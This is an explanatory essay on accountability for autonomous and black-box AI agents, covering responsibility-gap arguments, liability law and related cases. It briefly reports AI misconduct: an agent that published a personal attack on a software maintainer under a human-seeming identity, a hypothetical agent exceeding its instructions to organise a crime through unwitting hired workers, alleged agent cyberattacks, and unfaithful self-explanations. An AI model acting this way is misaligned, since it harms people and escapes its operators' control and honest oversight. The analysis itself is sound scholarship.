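# Accountability for the actions of black-box autonomous agents, and what explainable AI can contribute to it

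## What accountability means and why opaque agents make it hard

Accountability means that one party answers to another for what it did. People have long applied the idea to ministers, companies, doctors and civil servants, and now apply it to the use of autonomous agents, which are software or machines that choose and carry out actions without a person deciding each one. A self-driving car is one example, and another is an AI system that receives a goal in plain language and then browses, writes and sends messages to achieve it. When such an agent breaks a rule or harms someone, somebody still has to explain what happened, submit to judgment and put things right. Many agents, however, are black boxes, meaning that the people who must judge them cannot see or cannot understand how they work. Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to explain such systems' decisions in terms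 a person can follow, and much of the argument over accountability is about how far those explanations help.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers define accountability in many ways. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, found more agreement in 210 papers from six disciplines, including law, accounting and psychology. Nearly half of the papers never defined the term, but about three-quarters of those that did fit what he calls a minimal consensus. Under this consensus, accountability means answering for past conduct to someone with a legitimate claim on the work, through a process with several phases.

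### An account-giver and an account-taker

Most research on algorithmic accountability starts from a definition by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can also be called the account-giver, and the forum the account-taker. The account-taker may be a boss, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not have appointed the account-giver, as when a court judges an official it had no part in choosing.

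Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough for accountability, but Bovens also requires that the account-giver could face consequences, because otherwise they are only volunteering information. The consequence need not be a punishment or come from the account-taker. Many ombudsmen cannot fine anyone but still get wrongs repaired, and an audit office that finds waste usually leaves it to parliament to press the minister. By this test, a company that publishes a frank report after its agent misbehaves, but takes no questions and risks no consequences, has not yet been accountable to anyone.

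In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) applied the definition to software after reviewing 242 articles. Her version covers socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations and machines act together under shared norms. These systems need a "networked account", in which developers, decision makers and users must each justify their own part in the system's design or use, at different stages of its life and to different account-takers. Any of them may answer for a single component (a modular account) or for the whole system (an integral account).

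Under this definition, people and organisations give the account, and the machine is its subject. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (*Follow the Norm*, 2026) give the usual reason, that an AI system lacks legal personhood. For auditing, they nonetheless treat a language model as a "proxy actor" and read the reasons it prints beside its choices as a kind of account. They present this as a research method and do not claim that the model can bear blame.

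### Information, debate, judgment

Schillemans divides accountability into three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the account-taker examines the report and asks for more information, and the account-giver answers questions and justifies and defends its conduct. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to use any sanctions it has.

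Suppose a storm floods a street (an example adapted from Cranefield and Oren). The city council first reports what its drains can carry and when workers last cleared them. Residents ask why the drains are not larger, and the council replies that it plans for the kind of downpour that comes once in twenty years, as other cities do. An inquiry then decides whether that was good enough. To do so, it needs a norm, which is a law, rule, commitment or shared expectation about what a party must, may or must not do. Here the norm is accepted practice among cities, but a norm can also be as minor as the commitment someone makes by accepting a meeting invitation.

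Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent that may have to account for a task needs a trace of it, which is a stored record of the situation at each decision, the options it considered, the option it chose and why, and the result. Recording has to start long before anything goes wrong, when nobody can say exactly which details will matter. Recording everything takes substantial resources and may expose other people's private data.

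Cranefield and Oren, drawing on Elizabeth Gibbons's work on social accountability, list four kinds of remedy that can follow a judgment. The most common is redress, which corrects the error or gives the person what they were due in another way. Compensation pays for the harm. A sanction penalises those responsible. A guarantee against repetition changes the rules, training, budgets or monitoring that let the failure happen, and may include full public disclosure. A remedy does not always require a finding of fault. If a contractor followed every safety rule, there may be no case to answer, but a tribunal may still recommend a new precaution. However, organisations that respond to each failure by adding another form burden everyone, including staff who never made the mistake.

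### Neighbouring ideas

Writers often use several related terms interchangeably with accountability. One is answerability, the duty to respond when an account is demanded, whether or not a penalty follows. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientists Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh, in which a food company must give its tracking records to a regulator on request.

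Responsibility can be forward-looking or backward-looking. A lifeguard on duty has forward-looking responsibility for the pool, because looking after it is the lifeguard's task. A plumber whose badly fitted joint floods a kitchen has backward-looking responsibility for the flood, because the faulty work caused it. However, tracing an outcome to someone does not establish that they are to blame for it. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick imagines a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty and so brings together two strangers who later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but no one will demand an account of it.

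Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences of harm. It can exist without moral fault, as when an employer has to pay for a collision that its delivery driver caused, no matter how carefully it trained the driver.

Transparency is the easiest of these to mistake for accountability. Dutch and British school inspectors publish their reports on individual schools online. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, although school principals did increasingly feel obliged to explain themselves in public. Published reports can help people hold a school to account, but someone still has to ask the school for an explanation. The political scientist Jonathan Fox, whom Cranefield and Oren also discuss, distinguishes three levels. Access to information alone is "opaque" transparency, a right to answers adds a soft form of accountability, and the hard form also requires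 the power to sanction or compensate.

### What makes an agent a black box

An agent can be opaque for different reasons. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguishes three in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may deliberately keep the system secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to read it, so they would learn little from full disclosure. Machine learning systems are also opaque because of the nature of their algorithms and the scale at which they run.

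A large enough program is opaque even to experts, much as code is to readers without training. Learned systems are opaque for a different reason. The developer chooses examples and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs fit. The resulting system contains no line that reads "refuse if the applicant's income exceeds this amount". Since no one wrote the rule, there is no author who can explain what it was meant to do.

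A scripted software robot is the least opaque kind of agent. It performs office tasks through the same screens and forms as a clerk, a practice called robotic process automation (RPA), and it follows steps that a person wrote. If it copies the wrong figure into a form, someone with access can open the script and look for the faulty step. It is opaque mostly when a vendor keeps the code secret, or when years of patches have made the script too complex for any of the current staff to understand fully.

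*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 AI professionals. One of them, an engineer, says that in traditional software it is clear that line 300 of a particular file caused the problem, whereas a probabilistic system has no such line. This overstates how easy it is to trace faults in traditional software, since they can stay hidden for years, but a script does have a faulty line to find.

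A self-driving car combines different kinds of opacity. Traffic law sets explicit rules, and engineers write some of the car's behaviour as ordinary code, but the part that classifies a shape ahead as a pedestrian or a shadow is usually learned. Sensor records can show investigators where the car went and when it braked, but the manufacturer may control access to them, and even complete records may not show why the software misclassified the shape.

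Language-model agents are even harder to hold accountable. Their instructions are in loose everyday language, and a learned model produces both the plan and the actions. The firm that deploys an agent often rents the model from another firm and cannot inspect it. In one case, an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. According to Nguyen and colleagues, neither the operator nor observers could determine why. Nobody could identify the operator for over a week, because the agent had accounts and a blog under its own human-seeming identity. Unlike a plain script, a language-model agent can also give reasons for its actions in fluent prose, but those reasons may not be faithful, meaning that they may not report what led to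 the decision.

### Many hands

This debate focuses mostly on opacity. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, considers that focus too narrow, because accountability is a social practice with parties, forums and shared norms. The objection is fair, since even a full understanding of an algorithm would not settle who has to answer for it.

Political scientists noticed this difficulty in government well before AI became a concern. They have called it the problem of many hands since a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. So many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what, or how much each should answer for. Bovens describes an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", in which policies cross several desks and committees and the people who shape them leave before any failure shows.

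Bovens lists four ways to assign accountability when many people in an organisation contributed to an action. An account-taker can treat the whole organisation as a single account-giver, which avoids the search for individuals. It can hold the person at the top accountable, who takes the blame and then deals with subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for everything, which is quick but hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thinks this last approach is morally far more adequate, but it also requires the most detailed knowledge of who did what. Black boxes tend to obscure that knowledge, so opaque agents make account-takers more likely to turn to the organisation or its head.

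Autonomous agents spread responsibility across more people and systems. Nguyen and colleagues find it divided among teams inside a firm, among the firms that supply, deploy and use a system, and among sub-agents that an agent starts itself. For OpenClaw, the chain includes the framework's developers, model providers, plugin developers, platforms and individual operators, and the licence disclaims liability.

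Even a short causal chain can produce disagreement about who is accountable. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) draws several diagrams of the causes of a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Arizona. In one, the safety driver could directly influence the car's path. Another gives the driver no influence and therefore excludes them from those accountable. Some philosophers go further and argue that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, where no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm.

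### A refusal in a benefits office

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, a city benefits office handles claims with a scripted robot, a learned model and a clerk. The robot checks each claim against other records. The model, which the office bought from a supplier, scores the claim. The clerk reviews the file. As a safeguard, each of the three can object to a proposed refusal, but the refusal is stopped only if at least two object.

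A valid claim comes up for refusal. The robot does not flag it, the model's score supports the refusal, and the clerk, who sees the score but not how the model reached it, lets the refusal go ahead. The office sends the claimant a refusal letter without the reasons the law requires.

The claimant appeals to a tribunal, which becomes the account-taker. Possible account-givers include the clerk, the programmer who wrote the robot's script, the model's supplier, the manager who chose the two-objection rule and the office as a whole. The clerk can truthfully say that a lone objection would have changed nothing, and a lone objection from the robot or the model would have changed nothing either. Researchers have methods for calculating shares of responsibility in cases like this, but no division is obvious from common sense.

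Secrecy would stop the tribunal in the information phase. If the supplier treats its scoring method as a trade secret, the tribunal receives a number but no account of how the model produced it. Even if the supplier disclosed everything, complexity would stall the debate, because no one on the tribunal would know what to ask about thousands of pages of code and documentation. Kemper and Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom* (2018) that algorithms cannot be accountable without a critical audience. A tribunal that cannot follow the answers is not a critical audience, though it could hire an expert.

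An expert helps less with learned behaviour, since even the supplier's own engineers may be unable to say why this claim scored badly. This hampers the debate, but it harms the judgment phase most. The tribunal has to decide whether the score came from carelessly chosen training data, a sensible pattern that failed in this case, or something nobody could have foreseen, and each would justify a different verdict on the supplier and the office.

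Some remedies do not depend on that verdict. The tribunal can order redress straight away because it can establish without examining the model that the claim was valid and the letter lacked reasons. It could award compensation for the delay on the same basis. A sanction is harder to justify until the tribunal knows whose conduct was at fault. A guarantee against repetition requires that someone know what to change in the model or, failing that, decide to stop using its scores.

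## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

A tribunal looking for someone to sanction may find that everyone it considers has a good excuse. Some philosophers think this will keep happening with machines that learn, however well the tribunal investigates. The best-known argument for this view is in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where Matthias claimed that such machines cause harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

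### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and users who run the machine as described accept responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Responsibility for the harm a candle causes goes to whoever had control. Someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode and cannot control one that does.

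Matthias thinks machines that go on learning after they leave the factory break this pattern. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on, so neither its makers nor its users can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
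3. It is therefore unfair to hold the makers or users responsible for what it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So no one is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the loss of control with the lifts in a 90-floor office tower. Their software learns by trial and error, so it makes errors as it learns. During a week-long conference on floor 34, for example, it might leave idle lifts waiting there. If a lift leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and the missed meeting costs a lot of money, the manufacturer can reply that the software had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it still could not have predicted this failure.

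He leaves the claim that the machine cannot be responsible mostly implicit, but Goetze (2022) argues for it directly in *Mind the Gap*. Today's machines have no intentions or desires and do not respond to moral reasons, and it is doubtful that they know what they are doing. Goetze compares blaming them to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

Matthias accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician steers a Mars rover by radio with a twenty-minute signal delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, and he thinks modern societies cannot do without these machines.

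The weak point in this argument is the inference that people are not responsible for an action because they could not predict it. Although the manufacturer could not have predicted that this executive would miss this meeting, it could have predicted that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the one that matters to the executive.

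Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make this objection using the example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. Although the commander did not choose those deaths, he or she chose to rely on a weapon nobody could predict, and would have known better with enough training. Matthias's argument therefore works only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, or where everyone took all reasonable precautions against it.

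### Weapons and the wish to punish

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he objects that there would be nobody to punish if an autonomous weapon committed a wrong, because neither the programmers nor the commanders nor the machine would be morally responsible. Sparrow takes this as a reason not to deploy such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

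In Goetze's example, autonomous drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and kill a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The programmers say they never imagined such a situation, and the officers who ordered the mission say they could not reasonably have predicted it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's reply applies here too, and I expect it to be stronger in this case, since anyone who sends out a lethal weapon knows how much harm a mistake could do.

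In 2016, John Danaher described a related problem he called the retribution gap. People who suffer harm look for someone culpable and want that person punished. As robots cause more harm, there will more often be no one suitable to punish, since neither the robots nor their makers are likely to deserve it. Compensation may not satisfy people who want a wrongdoer punished, because they do not necessarily want money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, warn that people may then look for a scapegoat.

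Danaher has since argued that some gaps are useful. His later work distinguishes several kinds, including, according to a review in Jotwell, compensation gaps, where there is no one to pay for the harm. He argues that some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and that leaving such a choice to a machine can spare a person a heavy burden. He accepts every step of Matthias's argument and rejects only the assumption that a gap is always bad. His view is most plausible for choices such as who gets a hospital's last ventilator. It does not help when the machine made a mistake, and even in the ventilator case the patient's family could still ask who left the choice to a machine, and why.

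### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, each with its own causes.

A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed. When an automated car is in a crash, those involved may include the driver, the carmaker, the company that built the learning software, the drivers whose data trained it and the agency that approved it. Each may have a legitimate excuse. Opacity contributes to the gap because people find it harder to foresee and control what they cannot understand. But culpability gaps also arose in large bureaucracies, long before machine learning existed.

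In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, whether or not anyone wants to blame them. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system built with machine learning may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The system's opacity is a direct cause of this gap, and suppliers who keep their methods secret make it worse.

A public accountability gap is similar but concerns citizens and public agencies. Some US states hired private contractors to build systems for allocating welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. Technical opacity is one cause of the gap. Another is that digital systems have moved discretion from caseworkers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

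The active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job. They also imagine soldiers who know the laws of war but break them with a new weapon because they had too little training or gave in to pressure from superiors. Opacity does not cause this gap, because the manager could understand her product perfectly and still think privacy was someone else's concern.

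Opacity is therefore only one cause of each of the gaps in culpability, moral accountability and public accountability. Explaining the model would help the doctor a lot. It would help a welfare claimant less if the contractor still refused to talk, and it would not change the manager's view of her job.

### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap. He defends what *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) calls corrective responsibility, the responsibility to put things right in future. This challenges Matthias's first step, that responsibility always requires knowledge and control, because people can have a duty to correct a system even if they could not have predicted its last failure. Tigard's reply rebuts the claim that nobody has any responsibility, but it leaves open whether anyone deserves blame for the harm already done.

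Peter Königs (2022) mainly doubts that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem. On Tibebu and Shemtaga's reading, he thinks existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already made a similar case, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody is to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on the same terms, as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it.

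Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comparison assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is the hardest question. Engineers have long experience of what a safe bridge requires, but there is less agreement about learning systems. If engineers alone set the standard, they also decide when engineers are to blame. The objection is a good one for now, though it would weaken if regulators and courts developed standards for AI as they have for bridges.

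Goetze accepts that there may be no human to blame for what an autonomous system does, but he rejects the conclusion that no one has to take responsibility for it. In his view, developers are morally entangled with their systems because their agency has a special connection to what the systems do. Similarly, a dog owner may not be at fault if the dog bites a neighbour despite a properly locked gate, but it would be wrong for the owner to take no responsibility for the bite.

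This fits how many people think about harm they did not intend. But it gives less guidance when thousands of people at several firms contributed to one agent. A moral duty alone also gives the victim no one to enforce it. Goetze dismisses liability laws and professional codes as workarounds for the philosophical problem, but a victim may need one of them to get a remedy.

Matthias's argument still holds for blame, despite these replies, when nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm. It does not show that nobody has to explain the harm, pay for it or stop it happening again, and the law can make a party pay without finding it at fault.

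### Agents that hire people

Blame matters most in criminal law, where guilt usually depends on what a person intended or knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could organise a crime with no obvious criminal. A user gives the agent a lawful goal, a credit card and access to a platform for hiring people. The agent goes beyond its instructions and plans a crime. For example, it pays one person to collect a parcel and another to drive a van, and neither knows what the job is for.

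The workers lack criminal intent because they do not know about the crime, and the user never asked for one. The law does not recognise the agent as a person with a mind, so the agent cannot be guilty either. Agents can already hire people through platforms such as RentAHuman, where one advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

The gap Krook describes is in current criminal law, and legislators could narrow it. He proposes holding users and workers liable if they were reckless or ignored commonly known risks, and making developers liable for harm to the public.

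### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a stronger claim. They present a proof that, for some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the members of the group, including the software. An acceptable division has to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only members who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
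- Foreseeability bound: no member's share is larger than the probability that the member could have given to the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member receives more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. In one example, a diagnostic model feeds a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of two numbers. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

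Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and let *a* be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in these loops. By the theorem, no division meets all four conditions if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

The proof starts with outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can receive a share of the responsibility. To predict such an outcome, a member has to predict the AI agents, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody can do so with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is the autonomy score. No share can exceed this limit, so the shares of *n* members cannot total more than *n*(1 − *a*). With three members and an autonomy score of 0.7, each can bear at most 30 per cent and all three together at most 90 per cent,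 which leaves at least a tenth that nobody can bear.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions are too demanding even for cases without machines. Suppose a roofer carelessly throws a tile into a street that looks empty, and it kills a passer-by. If the chance of a death was one in ten thousand, the foreseeability bound limits the roofer's share of responsibility to 0.01 per cent. Completeness requires the shares to total 100 per cent, and nobody else can take the rest. The conditions therefore allow no acceptable way to hold the roofer responsible, which is absurd. Ordinary judgments of negligence depend on whether a careful person would have seen the risk and avoided it, and blame does not shrink in proportion to the odds.

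The claim about prediction is also doubtful, because an agent can act independently and still be predictable. An agent might ignore its supervisor's wishes 19 times out of 20, for reasons unrelated to anything the supervisor believes. Its autonomy score would be 0.95, which is supposed to mean that nobody could foresee the resulting harm with a probability above 5 per cent. But anyone who knew its record could be 95 per cent sure that it would ignore those wishes again.

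Real organisations do not have to divide responsibility among individuals in this way. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. An account-taker can also treat a company as a single account-giver, as Bovens describes. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. A tribunal can also demand a full explanation from each of the supplier of a model and the office that used it, because one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's.

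They also claim that transparency and explanations cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But in their model, making an agent more transparent lowers its autonomy score and can bring the group back below the threshold, so the claim is true largely because of how they define autonomy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples use invented numbers. The hospital's score is 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67. A trading firm comes close with 0.62, but it crosses the threshold only when they raise its agents' autonomy. A government office has no feedback loop, so the theorem never applies to it. They also simulated 3,000 random groups, which they say tests the model's consistency and not its fit to real organisations.

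### Unaccountability as an arrangement

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether anyone can act as account-giver. They draw on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that some roles exist only because institutions create them. A company's rules, for example, have to make someone a director, and expertise alone is not enough. Institutions must likewise make someone accountable, and that party must be capable of filling the role. They use the term "constitutive unaccountability" for an arrangement of people, software and institutions that includes no such party.

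Researchers used 15 papers and 27 of their own interviews to identify 20 conditions that produce a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible. Some are structural, such as a supply chain in which no firm is clearly in charge. Others are technological, such as opacity or decisions made too fast for anyone to check. The rest come from people's beliefs and incentives, including a habit of blaming the software.

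These conditions reinforce one another. Firms keep their models secret to protect their profits, which makes the models opaque to outsiders. That opacity makes a system harder to supervise while it runs, and in a long supply chain each firm can blame another. Explaining the model would therefore remove one condition but could leave the others in place.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in the case of OpenClaw, the system behind the agent that attacked a software maintainer. They worked from three public sources and acknowledge that the high count may partly reflect their choice of an unusually autonomous system.

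They call accountability in such arrangements unachievable "regardless of effort", but they mean effort that leaves the arrangement unchanged. They concede that most of the conditions could change with new rules, different liability laws or better incentives. Some firms could make progress just by deciding clearly who is responsible for what. The only condition they consider impossible to remove is that a machine cannot experience punishment or remorse.

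That is a reason not to hold the machine accountable, but it does not excuse the people behind it. One of their interviewees, a computer science professor, compares AI to a dog, because if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. The OpenClaw agent had an operator too, and a rule requiring agents to display the name of a registered operator would have given the maintainer someone to question.

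## The view that the people and companies behind an agent must answer

Many computer ethicists hold that the people and companies behind an agent are responsible for it much as an owner is for a dog, and courts have so far tended to follow this view. The agent acts on somebody's behalf, and the company that built it and any other company that deployed it expected to gain. On this view, they must account for their own part and put the harm right, even if none of them can explain why the agent acted as it did.

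### Tools and subordinates

Some people who hold this view regard an agent as a tool. Deborah Johnson, who also objected to the debate's focus on opacity, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that complex technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself. Designers decide how far a machine may act without supervision, firms decide whether to sell it, and regulators decide whether to allow it. People can also refuse a design that nobody is willing to answer for. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts, for example, could have added a fixed rule that no one waits longer than five minutes.

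Others compare agents to subordinates. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon acts in some sense, but under the authority of people who set its goals and can change or stop it. He holds those people responsible for its actions, much as a manager or commander is responsible for a subordinate's.

If an agent is compared to a tool, its user is responsible for everything it does. The comparison to a subordinate is a better fit for an agent that plans its own work, but it lets the company behind the agent argue, as employers sometimes can, that the agent went far outside its job. It also leaves unassigned the share of blame that a human subordinate would normally carry.

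Johnson's argument shows that people can avoid responsibility gaps, but it gives less reason to expect that they will. A firm that profits from an agent may prefer an arrangement in which nobody is accountable for what the agent does.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), written when most software still followed rules that programmers had set, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands. In her example, programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the massive overdoses that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients in the 1980s. The second is the attitude that bugs are inevitable, which leads people to treat the resulting harm as bad luck even when careful testing would have found the bug. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat,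 as when a clerk blames "the system" for a wrong bill. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their programs, but their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do.

All of these barriers can arise without machine learning. Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care for building software. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, so that a company would still have to explain itself after its insurer had paid. She called for strict liability for consumer software and software that could seriously affect society, which would make producers pay for harm caused by defects, however careful the producers had been.

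### Who can pay, insure and prevent

The case for strict liability is partly about fairness. An advocacy group quoted in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept its risks. The case is also practical, because a firm with ten thousand agents can estimate how often they cause harm, insure against it and include the cost in its prices, while a victim is usually harmed once and without warning. A firm that pays for every failure also has a reason to prevent failures, and it can often do so by limiting an agent's permissions, even if it doesn't understand the agent's reasoning.

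Holding a firm liable only works if the firm can pay. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage the use of agents unless firms can manage and insure the risk. That is a real drawback, but if no insurer will cover an agent at a price its deployer can afford, the agent may be too dangerous to use, and leaving the loss with strangers only hides the cost. Hobbyists who run agents from home and have no money are a harder case. Compensating their victims would require compulsory insurance, as with cars.

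In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), a reply to Sparrow, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That person need not have caused the harm, and would take on the burden in exchange for the prestige of the office.

If someone must sign to accept responsibility for an agent before it is deployed, there will always be a person who has to account for its actions, and that person will have a strong motive to ask for more tests before signing. It is more doubtful that signing justifies punishment. A general who agreed to be punished for a crime he did not commit or foresee still did not commit it, and bereaved families may see him as a paid scapegoat. Signing is a more convincing basis for duties to explain and compensate, which people often take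 on in advance, for instance when they guarantee a friend's loan. The signatory would also need the power to refuse deployment.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

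Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The wording about a separate entity is his, although press reports and the California analysis attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

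Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but Rivers could decide the case without it. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and the airline's own page showed that this was wrong. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without hearing how the chatbot had been built or tested, which brings the ruling close to strict liability in practice. But it is a weak precedent, because this tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the employee who represented the airline made few arguments. The case was also easier to prove than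 that of a job applicant who suspects that a model scored them unfairly but has no comparable evidence of the mistake.

### The defence California has closed

California has since barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

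The section leaves other defences open. A defendant can still present evidence that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that an earlier version of the bill would exclude such evidence, and the final text expressly protects it. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the forbidden argument, so the law mainly prevents future defendants from using it.

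In California, a company whose agent deletes a customer's records can no longer plead that the agent acted on its own initiative. It can still plead that the customer gave the agent permission to delete files, or that the supplier's latest update caused the error. In a negligence case, it can also plead that no careful company would have expected an agent to do this, which is very close to Matthias's argument. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish this plea from the one California has barred. Companies will find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable as reports of similar failures accumulate because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, the legal test is generally whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

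A public authority can also challenge a company's precautions directly. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court could decide whether the safeguards and monitoring were adequate without knowing why the agents acted as they did.

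### Strict liability for software in Europe

Thirty years after Nissenbaum's proposal, the European Union has gone further with a revised Product Liability Directive that makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. Directives do not apply to companies directly, so each member state must write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover AI and other software, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, but exempt free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

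An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to go on learning after it reaches the market. The maker of a learning lift therefore gains little by pointing out that the software changed its own settings. According to the law firm Covington (2025), manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise later while the product is under their control, for example because they failed to provide security updates. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, which removes Nissenbaum's fourth barrier for the harms the directive covers.

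Proving a defect in a black box could still defeat most claimants. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also lets courts presume what the claimant cannot show:

- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product broke mandatory safety rules, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, the court also presumes a defect.
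- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
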